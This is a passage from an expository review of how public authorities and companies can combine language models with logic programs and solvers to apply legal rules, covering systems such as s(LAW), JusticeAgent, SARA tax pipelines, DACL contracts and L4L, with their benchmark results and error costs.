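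Rhodes is mainly concerned with agents that meet unsorted rules at run time, without human help. A public authority has an easier task because it can have people mark the conditions once, before the first case arrives, and publish the result. A model is still useful as a second check. If its marking of a condition differs from the author's, a lawyer should look at that condition again. If the markings from several models match the author's, that is some reassurance, but they may all have missed the same thing.

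### Computing every lawful outcome

The simplest way to handle a marked condition is to refer it to a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who favour this for any provision that requires judgement, and Arias and his co-authors report that most Spanish legal scholars reject fully automated decisions where an authority has discretion. Referring a condition to a person lowers coverage, the share of cases that the system decides itself. Coverage falls less if the program asks only when the result depends on the answer. For example, a Madrid pupil with a sibling at the school already has the necessary link to it, so nobody needs to decide whether there was force majeure.

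An authority can also let a model decide and record its grounds, or bind the model to published rules of interpretation. The remaining option is to have a solver work out every lawful outcome and leave the choice to an official. Arias and his co-authors' system, s(LAW), takes this approach.

It uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming whose rules look like Prolog but can have several solutions. A solution, called an answer set, is a set of conclusions that exactly matches what the rules yield when you assume it. To leave force majeure open, the author writes two rules that block each other (the names here are simplified):

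```
force_majeure    :- not no_force_majeure.
no_force_majeure :- not force_majeure.
```

If we assume that there was force majeure, the second rule is blocked and the first yields force majeure, which matches the assumption. The opposite assumption works the same way. If we assume neither, both rules fire, and if we assume both, neither fires, so in both cases the result contradicts the assumption. That leaves two answer sets, one with force majeure and one without. Ordinary Prolog would loop between the two rules forever.

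Discretion uses the same device, but with legal limits around it:

```
criterion_applied(Pupil, C) :-
    school_criterion(Pupil, C),
    serves_purpose(C),
    not unlawful(C),
    not criterion_declined(Pupil, C).
criterion_declined(Pupil, C) :- not criterion_applied(Pupil, C).
```

If the school's criterion serves the purpose of the procedure and is lawful, there is one answer set in which the school applies it and one in which it doesn't. If the criterion is unlawful, the first rule can never fire, so only the answer set in which the school doesn't apply it remains. The program leaves missing facts open in the same way, such as whether a doubtful certificate is valid.

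Arias and his co-authors ran the program on six test pupils. It requires each pupil to have a general ground, such as a large family or certain welfare benefits, and a link to the school, such as a sibling there or a home nearby. All six want to move from a non-bilingual school into a bilingual class, so they also need an English certificate.

| Pupil | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large family, sibling at the school, certificate | Place |
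| 2 | As pupil 1, but no certificate | No place |
| 3 | Large family and certificate, but lives outside the district | Place if there was force majeure |
| 4 | Sibling at the school, benefits and certificate unknown | Place if the pupil has both |
| 5 | Foreign pupil, no other ground | Place if the school gives priority to foreign pupils |
| 6 | Member of an ethnic group that the school wants to favour | No place, because the criterion is unlawful |

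Each answer comes with a justification in plain language. In pupil 3's printout, a common requirement is met because of the large family, and the school counts as near because of force majeure, which is marked as an assumption. If an official thinks there was no force majeure, they can rule it out and run the program again, and it then finds no answer set in which pupil 3 gets a place. The official can also ask for the reasons against a place. For pupil 6, the program reports that the criterion promotes diversity but discriminates by race.

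This is a good way to show an official where a decision is still open, but the list of lawful outcomes is only as reliable as the author's entries. The author entered as facts that priority for foreign pupils promotes diversity and that priority for the ethnic group is racial discrimination. The program checks only for discrimination by sex, race and religion, so a criterion that discriminated against disabled pupils would pass if somebody had labelled it as promoting diversity. The paper's table of results also shows "yes" for pupils 3, 4 and 5, just as for pupil 1, so an official who didn't open the justification would miss the difference.

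The program also simplifies the procedure. The real rules award points, and a school's own criterion is worth only a few. In the program, that criterion can secure a place by itself, even for a pupil without the English certificate. Arias and his co-authors leave the points system for later work, and they report no trial with school officials.

Each further open condition can also double the number of outcomes, and no official will read hundreds of answer sets. The solver underneath s(LAW) helps by working backwards from the question and following only the conditions that bear on it. Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, object that such a solver may return an answer even when the rules as a whole contradict one another. Their own program, for Italian criminal law, computes complete answer sets instead. The distinction it draws between snatch theft and robbery depends partly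 on how closely the stolen object adhered to the victim's body, which nobody can measure objectively. The program produces one answer set for each level of closeness. If a photograph then shows a gap between the victim's waist and her handbag, the user adds that as a constraint, which removes the answer sets that don't fit. Evidence can therefore narrow an open term without anybody having to define it first.

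### Letting the model decide

Somebody still has to choose among the outcomes, and an authority may be tempted to let a model do it. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* gives reasons to doubt that this would work for general clauses such as good faith. It argues that better document search won't help where no reference material exists, and that agents won't help because nobody can break the term down into well-defined factors.

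*JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for criminal cases, which also involve weighing circumstances. It uses 256 concluded cases from 18 countries, with recordings, images and documents. For each case, lawyers wrote up the court's actual judgment and two flawed ones. The rigid one applies the statute to the facts and ignores the circumstances, while the ungrounded one argues from the story on unsupported legal grounds. A model judges the case without seeing the outcome, and the benchmark records which of the three judgments the model's is closest to in type of outcome and length of sentence.

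The test set contains 128 of the cases. The table shows some of the results, including JusticeAgent, a system by the same group that runs on the Qwen model:

| System | Closest to the court | Closest to rigid | Closest to ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with JusticeAgent | 85% | 9% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84% | 12% | 4% |
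| GPT-5.6 | 94% | 5% | 1% |

When the open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) missed the court's outcome, their answers were mostly close to the ungrounded version, while the commercial models' answers were mostly close to the rigid one. The finding for commercial models rests on few cases. GPT-5.6 missed only eight outcomes, with seven of those answers close to the rigid version. Gemini 3.8 Flash, another commercial model, split seven to five, which could easily be chance.

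JusticeAgent uses an "element graph" to separate establishing the facts from weighing the circumstances. Each node is an element of the offence that the statute requires, and the arrows show which elements depend on others. In an assault case, for example, the injury determines the seriousness, which in turn determines the charge. A node stores the evidence, a finding that cites the evidence, and a status of "open", "found" or "unestablished". A separate agent investigates each element, and the judge agent starts only when no node is open. The judge agent may rely only on facts in the findings and must cite a node for every element of the charge. It then weighs the circumstances to decide the sentence, which the graph does not fix, using notes on what courts have done in comparable cases.

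Removing the graph raised the number of ungrounded outcomes from 7 to 17, which is fairly good evidence that the graph works as intended. But replacing the audio recordings with written descriptions lowered the average score by 24 points, compared with 10 for removing the graph. Tu and colleagues also say that the notes on comparable cases protect against rigid outcomes, but their figures don't show this, since both kinds of miss rose by just two cases without the notes.

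The benchmark compares only outcomes, so it may count a well-argued judgment as ungrounded because its sentence happens to resemble the ungrounded version. It also takes the court's decision as the target, although a judge with discretion could often have lawfully passed a different sentence. A high score therefore means a model usually decides as the court did. The graph is probably the more useful idea for a permit office, because it requires a model to record its finding on each condition before weighing anything.

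### Binding the model to published rules of interpretation

Courts have long used canons of construction, which are conventions for reading a text, to limit their own freedom of interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tries the same approach with AI models. The rules were 56 principles adapted from those Anthropic published for its Claude models, and the cases came from real chatbot conversations. Five open-weight models judged whether the chatbot's replies complied with the principles. For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

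He and colleagues then took the five principles that caused the most disagreement and told all the models to use the same method of interpretation. They tried a narrow reading of the text, a broad reading of its purpose and ten more specific canons. Disagreement was generally highest, or close to it, when the models had no method to follow. How much a method helped depended on the principle, so an authority couldn't pick one method and apply it to every principle.

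Their other approach was to rewrite the rule. One model judged each conversation under each of the twelve methods, while another proposed new wordings to make the twelve judgments agree. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all twelve agree, about 0.41 when one differs from the rest, and 1 when they split evenly. Rewording lowered the average entropy for all five rules they tried, for example from 0.27 to 0.03 for a rule on torture and from 0.41 to 0.03 for one on threats to humanity.

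The torture rule shows how such a revision can change a rule's meaning. The original says that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture, and the revision says that it must not "promote or condone" it. A neutral history of torture would satisfy the revision but arguably not the original. Most of the seven people who compared the chosen revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning, but in three of the five rules a duty to do something had become a duty to avoid something. As with Rhodes's more detailed instructions, agreement increased, but this did not guarantee that the agreed answer was right.

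These were rules for chatbots, and nobody has shown the same gains with a benefits statute. But agencies in the United States already do similar work when they turn vague statutes into precise regulations through a formal process that leaves a public record. A model could help an agency find wording that its officials interpret differently from one another. The agency would then have to adopt any new wording through that process, because a rewrite can change the law by changing a duty.

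### Whether formalising a vague term makes law

The same worry applies to any decision structure that defines an open term. Suppose whoever writes the Madrid structure defines force majeure as an official weather emergency that closes a school. A school that burned down would no longer count, although no legislature or court decided that. According to Arias and his co-authors, encoding vague concepts used to require an expert to choose a single interpretation, so such choices were routine. They also mention a translation of a Singaporean rule on lawyers' conduct that amended the word "business" in the rule itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that a coded clause has only the authority its legislation gives it. The definition therefore doesn't bind a court, but it will still determine the result for every family that doesn't go to court.

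The reply is that officials also settle the meaning of terms like force majeure. An official who for years has accepted floods but never fires has done so, and the families have no text to read or challenge. Another official in the same office may have settled on a different meaning. A definition in a published structure is at least the same for everyone, and a lawyer can find it.

That is a good answer to the charge of secrecy, provided that the authority publishes the definition and says it is an interpretation, but a weaker answer to the charge of making law. An official can depart from habit in an unusual case, whereas a program applies the same mistake to every applicant until somebody changes it. One remedy is to keep the interpretation separate from the statute. Because earlier judgments are not binding in Italy, Dovier and his co-authors mark the rules learned from them, so the user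 can see whether a result rests on the criminal code or on past cases. An authority could likewise leave "force majeure" in the structure as it appears in the law and put the definition in a separate, dated rule that names the office that adopted it. A family could then challenge the definition without disputing the rest of the structure, and an official could set it aside for a school that had burned down.

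## Letting the model establish facts while the structure draws the conclusion

Once an authority has fixed its rules and decided who interprets the open terms, it can limit a language model to reading the applicant's papers and supplying a value for each condition. A solver then applies the rules to those values to determine whether a permit, benefit or tax reduction is due. This is the strictest division of labour between model and solver, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the model has mapped the facts to the conditions correctly.

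### From a story to a list of facts

One of the cases in SARA, the benchmark of US tax questions, concerns a widow called Alice. She married Bob in 1998, their son Charlie was born in 1999, and Bob died on 1 January 2017. In 2019 Charlie lives in the home that Alice maintains, and her gross income is $236,422. The question is how much tax she owes for 2019. Sadowski and Chudziak (2025), in *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning*, show the facts that a model extracts from this story (the names here are simplified):

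```
married(Alice)
deceased_spouse(Alice, Bob)
claims_dependent(Alice, Charlie)
maintains_household_for_dependent(Alice, Charlie)
adjusted_gross_income(Alice, 236422)
```

A solver concludes from the second and fourth lines that Alice is a "surviving spouse", who pays tax at the rates for married couples. A program then subtracts the standard deduction of $24,000 and applies the tax brackets to the remaining $212,422. The result, $62,000.42, is correct.

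But US law grants this status only for the two years after the year of death, so 2019 is the last year in which Alice can use it. The five lines don't include a date for Bob's death, and the rule as Sadowski and Chudziak describe it doesn't require one. If Bob had died in 2009, the same five lines could describe the case, and the rule would still give Alice the couple's rates. A fixed vocabulary makes the derivation easy to check, but facts it can't express can't affect the result.

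Sadowski and Chudziak found this problem elsewhere in their system. In another case, Alice earned $33,408 and had four itemised deductions totalling $9,582. The vocabulary had no term for itemised deductions, so the model left them out and the system overestimated her tax. In some joint returns, the model recorded that a person was married and filing jointly but not who the spouse was, so the program couldn't combine the two incomes. The vocabulary had a term for that link, but the model had no indication that the calculation depended on it.

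### Encoding tax cases, with the option to refuse

SARA consists of nine sections of the federal tax code and 376 short invented cases. In 276 of the cases, the task is to decide whether a provision applies, and in the other 100 it is to calculate an amount of tax. Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2020), who introduced SARA, asked whether researchers should automate the translation of cases into formal facts or improve machine reading until nobody needed a solver. The first option was attractive because the solver had a perfect score on expert translations, as Holzenberger and Van Durme reported.

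*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) tested this approach on the 100 tax amounts. The pipeline uses rules that experts translated into Prolog once, by hand. For each new case, a small model ranks the other 99 by how similar their logical structure is, and the pipeline puts the five closest into the prompt with their expert translations. A second model then encodes the new case in the same style. The examples matter because a payment or a marriage can reasonably be encoded in several ways, and the rules match only one of them. Prolog then loads the rules and the facts and calculates the tax. If the program fails to run, returns no usable amount or takes more than ten seconds, the system gives no answer and leaves the case to a tax professional.

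Jurayj and colleagues compared this with a direct answer from the model and with a version in which the model had to write both the rules and the facts in Prolog. They also tried running the encoding twice and accepting the answer only if both runs agreed. An answer counts as right if it matches the true tax to the nearest dollar. Each cell shows the number of right, wrong and refused cases out of 100:

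| Model | Direct answer | Model writes rules and facts | Model writes facts only | Facts only, two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 | 84 / 6 / 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 | 81 / 5 / 14 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 | 74 / 8 / 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 / 78 / 0 | 11 / 43 / 46 | 78 / 18 / 4 | 73 / 9 / 18 |
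| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 | 20 / 3 / 77 |

Expert rules and examples raised GPT-4.1's correct answers from 39 to 87. Compared with answering directly, GPT-4.1 gained 39 cases and GPT-5 only 10, while R1 did far worse with the solver than without it. R1 and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and both encoded facts less well than their ordinary counterparts, V3 and GPT-4.1. Jurayj and colleagues suspect that reasoning models try to solve the case themselves instead of transcribing it for Prolog to solve. All five models are now old, so the ranking is of little use for choosing a model today.

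Refusing to answer when the program fails catches only some of the errors, because a program with a misread date or income usually still runs. With the facts-only method, GPT-5 failed to get 14 cases right. The system refused to answer five of them and answered the other nine incorrectly.

The conditions were also favourable. The nine sections had been edited to remove ambiguities, and each case is a short description that contains the relevant facts. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a large collection of legal tests that includes SARA, calls the dataset a simplified version of real-world cases. An authority would also need its own expertly encoded cases, which don't exist for a new law.

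### What the errors cost

A wrong answer can be a dollar out or $50,000 out, so Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what each system's mistakes would cost. They assume that the provider of the tax service pays for its errors, and charge each case as follows:

- If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the whole overpayment.
- If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of the true amount, whichever is larger, the cost is 20% of the shortfall, which is the statutory penalty.
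- If it refuses, the cost is $270, the average amount an American spends on filing a return.
- Otherwise, the cost is zero.

If the true tax is $20,000, an answer of $21,000 costs $1,000, one of $10,000 costs $2,000, and one of $16,000 costs nothing. The average cost over all cases is the "break-even price", the lowest fee at which the service would cover these costs. A system that always refuses has a break-even price of $270.

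| Model | Direct answer | Facts only | Facts only, two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $299 | $16 | $29 |
| GPT-4.1 | $533 | $248 | $40 |
| o3 | $6,432 | $60 | $58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $739 | $469 | $271 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $304 | $379 | $215 |

The lowest figure, $15.78, is the basis for the claim that such a system could save the average taxpayer over 90% of the cost of filing. In their discussion, Jurayj and colleagues attribute this figure to two agreeing runs, but their results table lists it for a single run of GPT-5 and lists $29.28 for two.

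The difference between those two figures comes entirely from refusals. With one run, five refusals add $13.50 to the average cost per case, and nine wrong answers add $2.28. With two runs, ten refusals add $27.00, and the six remaining wrong answers still add $2.28. The second run therefore removed three errors that cost nothing under the formula. For GPT-4.1, the second run was well worth having, because it caught at least one very expensive mistake and cut the cost of wrong answers from about $234 per case to $2.28.

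These cost estimates are rough. The 90% confidence interval for GPT-4.1's single run is plus or minus $342, which is more than the estimate, because a few large errors dominate a sample of 100. The formula also leaves out the cost of translating the statutes and assigns no cost to a shortfall of $4,000, although the taxpayer would still owe the money. Still, putting a price on refusals, overestimates and underestimates is a much better way to compare systems than accuracy alone, and a benefits office could do the same with its own prices.

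### Extracting facts in smaller steps

The tax pipeline encodes a whole case in one step. *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2025) instead divides the work into three steps and applies them to the American hearsay rule. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove the truth of what the statement asserts. In one test case, the issue is whether Martin punched James, and the evidence is that Martin smiled and nodded when an officer at the scene asked him if he had.

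The model first identifies the disputed issue, the statement (the smile and nod) and the assertion (that Martin punched James). It then decides whether each condition of the rule holds and gives a reason. For example, the nod counts as a statement because it answered a question, and it was made out of court because the scene of a fight is not a courtroom. Finally, a solver applies the rule and concludes that the evidence is hearsay because all the conditions hold. A remark in English offered only to show that the speaker knew English would not be hearsay, because it would not be offered to prove that its content was true.

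On 94 test cases, all six models were less accurate with these three steps than when they were shown a few solved examples. The models too often marked conditions as met. Llama 3.3 recognised all 41 real cases of hearsay, but its precision implies that it also labelled 44 of the other 53 cases as hearsay.

Sadowski and Chudziak then had the model judge opposites as well, such as "in court" and "out of court". This raised the accuracy of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, from 78% to 94%, compared with 79% for solved examples alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 80% with solved examples to 66% with the three steps and 63% with opposites. o1 reached 84% when it did everything in a single call without the solver, so separating the steps probably helped that model. An authority would have to test the method on its own model and conditions before relying on it.

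*Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026), a follow-up with eleven models, found an overall improvement across hearsay, scientific texts and clinical-trial eligibility. In the clinical task, the model must judge whether a statement follows from the trial's criteria, which is the question the system has to answer, so little is left for the solver. The paper also tested the method on diagnosing respiratory infections, where the same symptoms can fit several illnesses and no rule settles the answer. There the method had an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases, of 0.145, against 0.979 for solved examples. Fact mapping followed by a solver makes sense only where the rules determine the result.

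SOLAR, the system in *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning*, adds a preparatory stage in which several model agents extract concepts and rules from the tax statutes, combine them, check them for consistency and write a program. The agents revise the result until it solves a set of training cases. In the experiment, o1 produced the rules once, and every model used that version. Ordinary models averaged 76.4% on 96 SARA cases with SOLAR, compared with 18.8% when they answered directly and 58.3% when they wrote a new program for each case.

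Those percentages aren't comparable with the results of Jurayj and colleagues, because SOLAR's test accepts any answer within 10% of the true tax. For the widow who owes $62,000, anything from about $55,800 to $68,200 would pass. The two reasoning models did slightly worse with SOLAR (82.3% on average) than with direct answers (87.0%), and much worse than when they wrote their own programs (about 95%). SOLAR therefore helped only the cheaper models, and of those, GPT-4.1 mini did barely better with SOLAR than when it wrote its own program.

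### Translating a contract once

A company that processes thousands of invoices under the same contract has little reason to make a model reread it for each invoice. In *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026) describe a system from their company, Delos AI, that uses a large model once, to translate the contract into a graph of typed variables, conditions, price brackets and formulas. They call the format DACL, for Deterministic Autonomous Contract Language. A type checker looks for structural errors such as overlapping brackets, another model generates test cases, and a legal engineer reviews the graph before anyone uses it. When the parties amend a clause, the system retranslates only that clause and keeps the old version for earlier dates.

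At run time, a small model, GPT-5 mini, still chooses the relevant clause and passes the facts of the invoice to the graph. If a 0.6-ton shipment travels 348 miles, for example, the graph selects the rate for shipments between 0.5 and 0.75 tons, multiplies it by the distance and adds a fuel surcharge based on that week's diesel price. The same values always give the same amount, and the graph records each branch and intermediate figure.

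Sójka and Kowalczyk tested DACL on four real contracts and 400 synthetic events. It got 99.5% right, compared with 82.8% for GPT-5.2 on medium reasoning, the best of the models that read the full contract each time. Most of the difference came from the transport contract, which has 76 branches and price brackets. DACL got 98% of those events right and GPT-5.2 got 46%. Across the models without the graph, 71% of errors involved tracking the wrong variable or state, such as applying one weight class's rate to another, while purely arithmetic errors were rare.

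The system used 1.35 million tokens (units of text), about a tenth of the 13.44 million that GPT-5.2 used. It processed a transport event in 27 seconds, compared with about 164 for GPT-5.2. Sójka and Kowalczyk report that it cuts costs by over 90% for high-volume work and has been in live use for more than a year with over 150 agreements. These are a vendor's own figures, and a fairer comparison would have given GPT-5.2 only the relevant clauses.

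Both of DACL's errors came from the small model, which chose the wrong clause in one case and supplied incomplete facts in the other. Because the events were short and tidy, the test is better evidence of how well DACL applies complicated terms than of how well it reads messy documents. DACL also cannot represent terms like "reasonable care". Sójka and Kowalczyk call human review mandatory, because the graph would repeat any translation error on every invoice.

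### How misread facts add up

A model that reads single facts very accurately can still get many decisions wrong. Suppose a permit depends on four conditions, and a model reads each one correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it reads all four correctly is 0.98⁴, or about 0.9224, so it would misread at least one condition in about 776 of 10,000 applications.

The number of wrong decisions depends on who applies. Suppose the authority grants the permit only if all four conditions hold (the wind-turbine rule has the same form):

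| Conditions that really hold | What a single misreading does | Wrong decisions per 10,000 such applications |
|---|---|---|
| All four | Always turns a grant into a refusal | 776 |
| Three | Turns a refusal into a grant if it affects the failed condition | 188 |
| Two | Never changes the result | 4 |

The last four errors occur only when the model misreads two facts in the same application. If 6,000 of the 10,000 applicants meet all the conditions, 3,000 miss one, and 1,000 miss two, then the model's misreadings cause about 466 wrongful refusals and 57 wrongful grants, even though the solver makes no mistakes. In roughly 250 other applications, the decision is right but the file contains a false statement about the applicant.

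Independence is a strong assumption, because a bad scan might spoil all four values at once. The number of affected applications could range from 200, if every misreading fell in the same applications, to 800, if no application had more than one.

In a test on real documents, the share of eligible cases that a system accepted was close to the product of its success rates on the individual conditions. Hamotskyi, Gautam and Hänig (2026), in *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses*, tested models on a task of the German central bank, which accepts a bond as security for a loan only if it meets certain conditions. The study covers six of them, including an approved currency and repayment in full. For eligible bonds, Llama 3.3 recognised four of the conditions almost every time, full repayment 91% of the time and the bond's rank among the issuer's debts 87%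 of the time. Multiplying these rates gives 79%, and the system accepted 80% of the eligible bonds. For a second model, Command-R, multiplication gives 80%, and the system accepted 82%.

The errors multiply faster when a condition needs legal judgement. In *Machina Pauliana*, Boven, Behnke and Graus (2026) hand-coded a Dutch rule in Catala. The rule lets the administrator of a bankrupt company cancel transactions that harmed its creditors, such as a director selling himself the company car shortly before the collapse. Models supplied dates and yes/no values, including whether the debtor knew or ought to have known of the harm. The final verdict was right in six or seven of ten court cases, depending on the model. The models did by far the worst on the values concerning knowledge, with F1 scores of 0.25 or less, and giving them earlier judgments to read brought no clear improvement. Most of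 the cases came from a journal that selects them for their legal interest, so results would probably be better on routine cases.

In one of these cases, all three models found the debtor's knowledge unproven, which was enough to reverse the verdict. The court had treated that knowledge as established because nobody had sufficiently disputed it, but this was hard to tell from the facts the models received. A solver has to accept a model's finding on what somebody knew, though it can correct a model's reasoning about dates. When one model claimed that a transaction from 2005 fell within a year of a bankruptcy in 2009, the Catala program calculated the interval from the dates and rejected the claim, but the model's written explanation still contained it.

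### Catching misread facts

A quotation makes a value much easier to check. For conditions such as the currency, Hamotskyi and colleagues' system stores the standardised value, the wording in the document and an exact quote with its surroundings. A program can search the document for the quote and reject the value if the quote is missing. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), a study of extracting facts from criminal-court opinions, reports that a verification step effectively eliminated invented text. Numbers should match exactly, because software that looks for similar wording treats "USD 10.000,00" and "USD 100.000,00" as nearly the same.

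A genuine quote can still be the wrong evidence, since a prospectus may mention several currencies, only one of which is the bond's own. A model may also reach the right answer about a condition by accident. For example, the bank requires a fixed principal amount, so a model that picks up some other fixed amount will still report that the condition holds. A person has to judge whether the quote supports the value, but reading a sentence is much faster than reading a prospectus of several hundred pages.

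The applicant can do some of this checking. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that ordinary models are fast enough for taxpayers to correct and clarify their information as they go. The questions should be about everyday facts, since Alice can confirm when Bob died but may not know whether she is a "surviving spouse" in the legal sense. If applicants in the permit example noticed four out of five misreadings, the model's effective accuracy per condition would rise from 98% to 99.6%, and the number of affected applications would fall from 776 to about 159. People have more reason to correct mistakes that hurt them than mistakes that help them, so confirmation would mainly prevent wrongful refusals, which are most of the errors under a rule of this kind. The authority still needs documents to support the values that favour the applicant.

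Repeating the extraction removes only some of the errors. When Jurayj and colleagues required two runs to agree, GPT-5's wrong answers fell from nine to six and GPT-4.1's from eight to five. Random errors would rarely produce the same wrong amount twice, so most of the remaining errors are probably ones the model makes consistently. Comparing two different methods is a stronger check, but it leaves more cases unanswered. When GPT-4.1's direct answer had to match the answer from its encoded facts, it answered only 47 of the 100 cases, all correctly.

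A system should also distinguish evidence that a condition fails from a lack of evidence either way. The central-bank system treats a bond as ineligible if the model misses a single condition. Hamotskyi and colleagues regard this as a safe bias because a person can review the rejected bonds, although about one in ten of the bonds the system accepted was in fact ineligible. In a benefits office, the same design would refuse someone benefits because a payslip was missing. DACL's engine handles this better by stopping and reporting which value is missing, so that the office can ask for the document.

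How readily a system should refuse to answer depends on how much its mistakes harm the people affected. GPT-5's second run added five refusals, at $270 each, to remove three wrong answers, or $450 per error avoided. The tax formula assigned those three errors a cost of zero, so the second run looked like a waste of money. An office that values the harm of wrongly refusing someone a benefit at more than $450 would conclude that the second run was worth the money.

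## Letting the model reason and checking its derivation

A model that only fills in values can't argue that a later judgment changes what a rule means, or that a different provision covers the case. An authority can instead let the model choose the provisions, argue from them and propose a decision. The formal structure then tests or documents the argument.

Suppose a county uses a model to decide on food benefits, and the model wrongly concludes that a household's income is too high. What happens next depends on what the structure does:

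- If the structure constrains the model, the model supplies only the income, and a solver compares it with the limit. The model never proposes a refusal.
- If it checks the model, the model proposes a refusal and an argument for it, and a solver rejects the argument before the letter goes out.
- If it records the model's work, the refusal goes out, but a log of the provisions the model looked up can help a reviewer find the mistake later.

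### Two advocates, a solver and a judge

L4L, the system in *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, checks arguments about Chinese criminal law. Before any case arrives, a model translates the articles of the criminal code into constraints for the solver Z3. Each article has a condition that fixes whom and what it covers, and several clauses with their own thresholds and penalties:

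article covers the act ∧ clause's conditions hold → act prohibited ∧ penalty = the clause's range

The system then runs the constraints on real cases with known outcomes and repairs them when the results are far off.

In the paper's example, Gong Qiang sells 10 grams of MDMA for 1,000 yuan and later surrenders to the police. One agent is told to maximise conviction and another to maximise acquittal. Both read the story and fill in the same form. The prosecution agent enters Gong as the organiser, while the defence agent enters him as an intermediary and adds that the purity of the drug is unknown. Another model turns both forms into constraints.

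The solver then works through the clauses on drug trafficking, from the most severe to the least. Under an interpretation by China's Supreme People's Court, the "relatively large quantity" band for MDMA starts at 20 grams, so the clauses for larger amounts fail. The clause for small amounts passes, and it carries a maximum of three years in prison. A judge agent then writes the verdict and chooses a sentence within that range, guided by similar past cases. It recommends about one year, close to the real sentence, whereas a model given only a prompt recommended two years.

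Both advocates entered the weight as 6 grams, although it is 10 in the story. The solver didn't detect the error because it processes only the forms. The mistake did no harm here, since both amounts are below 20 grams. But if Gong had sold 24 grams and both advocates had entered 14, the solver would have approved the wrong penalty range. Opposing instructions are a good way to bring out disputed points, such as Gong's role. They offer less protection against a misreading, because both advocates run on the same model.

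The solver's test also doesn't prove that a clause applies. It keeps a clause that is "satisfiable" together with the facts, meaning that at least one way of filling in the unknowns makes everything true. If nobody had entered a weight, the solver could assume any weight. Even the most severe clause would then be satisfiable, and L4L would choose it, because it tries that clause first and stops at the first success. L4L gives every field a default value, which should prevent this, but the default may then decide the case. To prove that a clause applies, a program has to use the solver to search for a situation in which the facts are true and the clause does not apply. If no such situation exists, the clause follows from the facts.

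L4L runs on GPT-5.2, so the fairest comparison is with GPT-5.2 by itself. Every row of the table except the last gives results for LeCaRDv2, a large collection of Chinese criminal cases. The last row uses short cases with deliberately altered facts. "Specific provisions" define offences, while "general provisions" cover matters such as intent, participation and surrender. Precision is the share of the provisions the system named that the court also applied, and recall is the share of the court's provisions that the system found.

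| Measure | GPT-5.2 alone | L4L |
|---|---|---|
| General provisions, precision | 23% | 34% |
| General provisions, recall | 46% | 46% |
| Specific provisions, precision | 71% | 81% |
| Specific provisions, recall | 81% | 77% |
| Average sentencing error | 8.8 months | 8.3 months |
| Provisions found after a change of facts | 60% | 63% |

L4L mainly improves precision, as you would expect from a filter that discards provisions. It lists fewer wrong provisions but misses a few more of the specific ones. The improvement in sentencing is about two weeks. The court did not apply about two-thirds of the general provisions that passed the whole process, so passing the solver is weak evidence that a court would agree.

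The paper bases a stronger claim for the solver on a test that removes one component at a time. Without formal reasoning, the average sentencing error rises from 8.3 months to 20.9. But GPT-5.2 alone is off by only 8.8 months, so the pipeline without its solver is far less accurate than the model with no pipeline. The test therefore shows that the other parts of L4L depend heavily on the solver, but not that adding a solver to a capable model cuts its errors by more than half.

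The final judgment can also depart from the solver's result. The paper reports that the judge agent followed that result in 94.6% of LeCaRDv2 cases and 97.2% of cases in LEEC, a second dataset that treats each defendant separately. In the remaining cases, L4L issued a judgment that differed from what the solver had approved. An authority could prevent much of this by having a program compare the final decision with the solver's result and block any mismatch. The whole procedure takes only about ten model calls and 107 seconds per case, and costs about eight US cents.

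### Checking the reasons in a benefits letter

A check can also start from an authority's decision letter. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) does this for CalFresh, California's part of the federal food-assistance programme. When a county refuses or ends someone's benefits, it must send a "Notice of Action" that gives the legal basis. The system tests whether the stated reason fits California's regulations, regardless of whether an official, a model or an older program made the decision.

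The system begins with an ontology, a controlled vocabulary for the things the rules mention and how they relate. A program collects nouns and verbs from the regulations, merges those with nearly the same meaning, and keeps a citation for each resulting term, such as "GrossIncome" or "HouseholdSize". OpenAI's o1 then translates each provision into a rule that uses only this vocabulary. For each case, o1 translates the reason given in the notice in the same way, and a script extracts the facts from the appeal hearing record. A solver tests whether the rules, reason, facts and decision can all be true together. If they can't, it returns an "unsatisfiable core", a small set of rules that produce the conflict, with the provision number for each rule.

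One case concerns a man in San Diego who lived alone. He earned $728.11 a month from his job and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits. The county ended his food benefits because his gross income was above the limit for one person, which the system takes to be $2,082. The regulation becomes:

GrossIncome > GrossIncomeLimit(HouseholdSize) → not eligible

His total of $2,678.41 is over the limit, so the solver finds no conflict with the county's decision. When Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla change only the decision, to "eligible", the solver finds a conflict and identifies section 63-409.111, the income rule.

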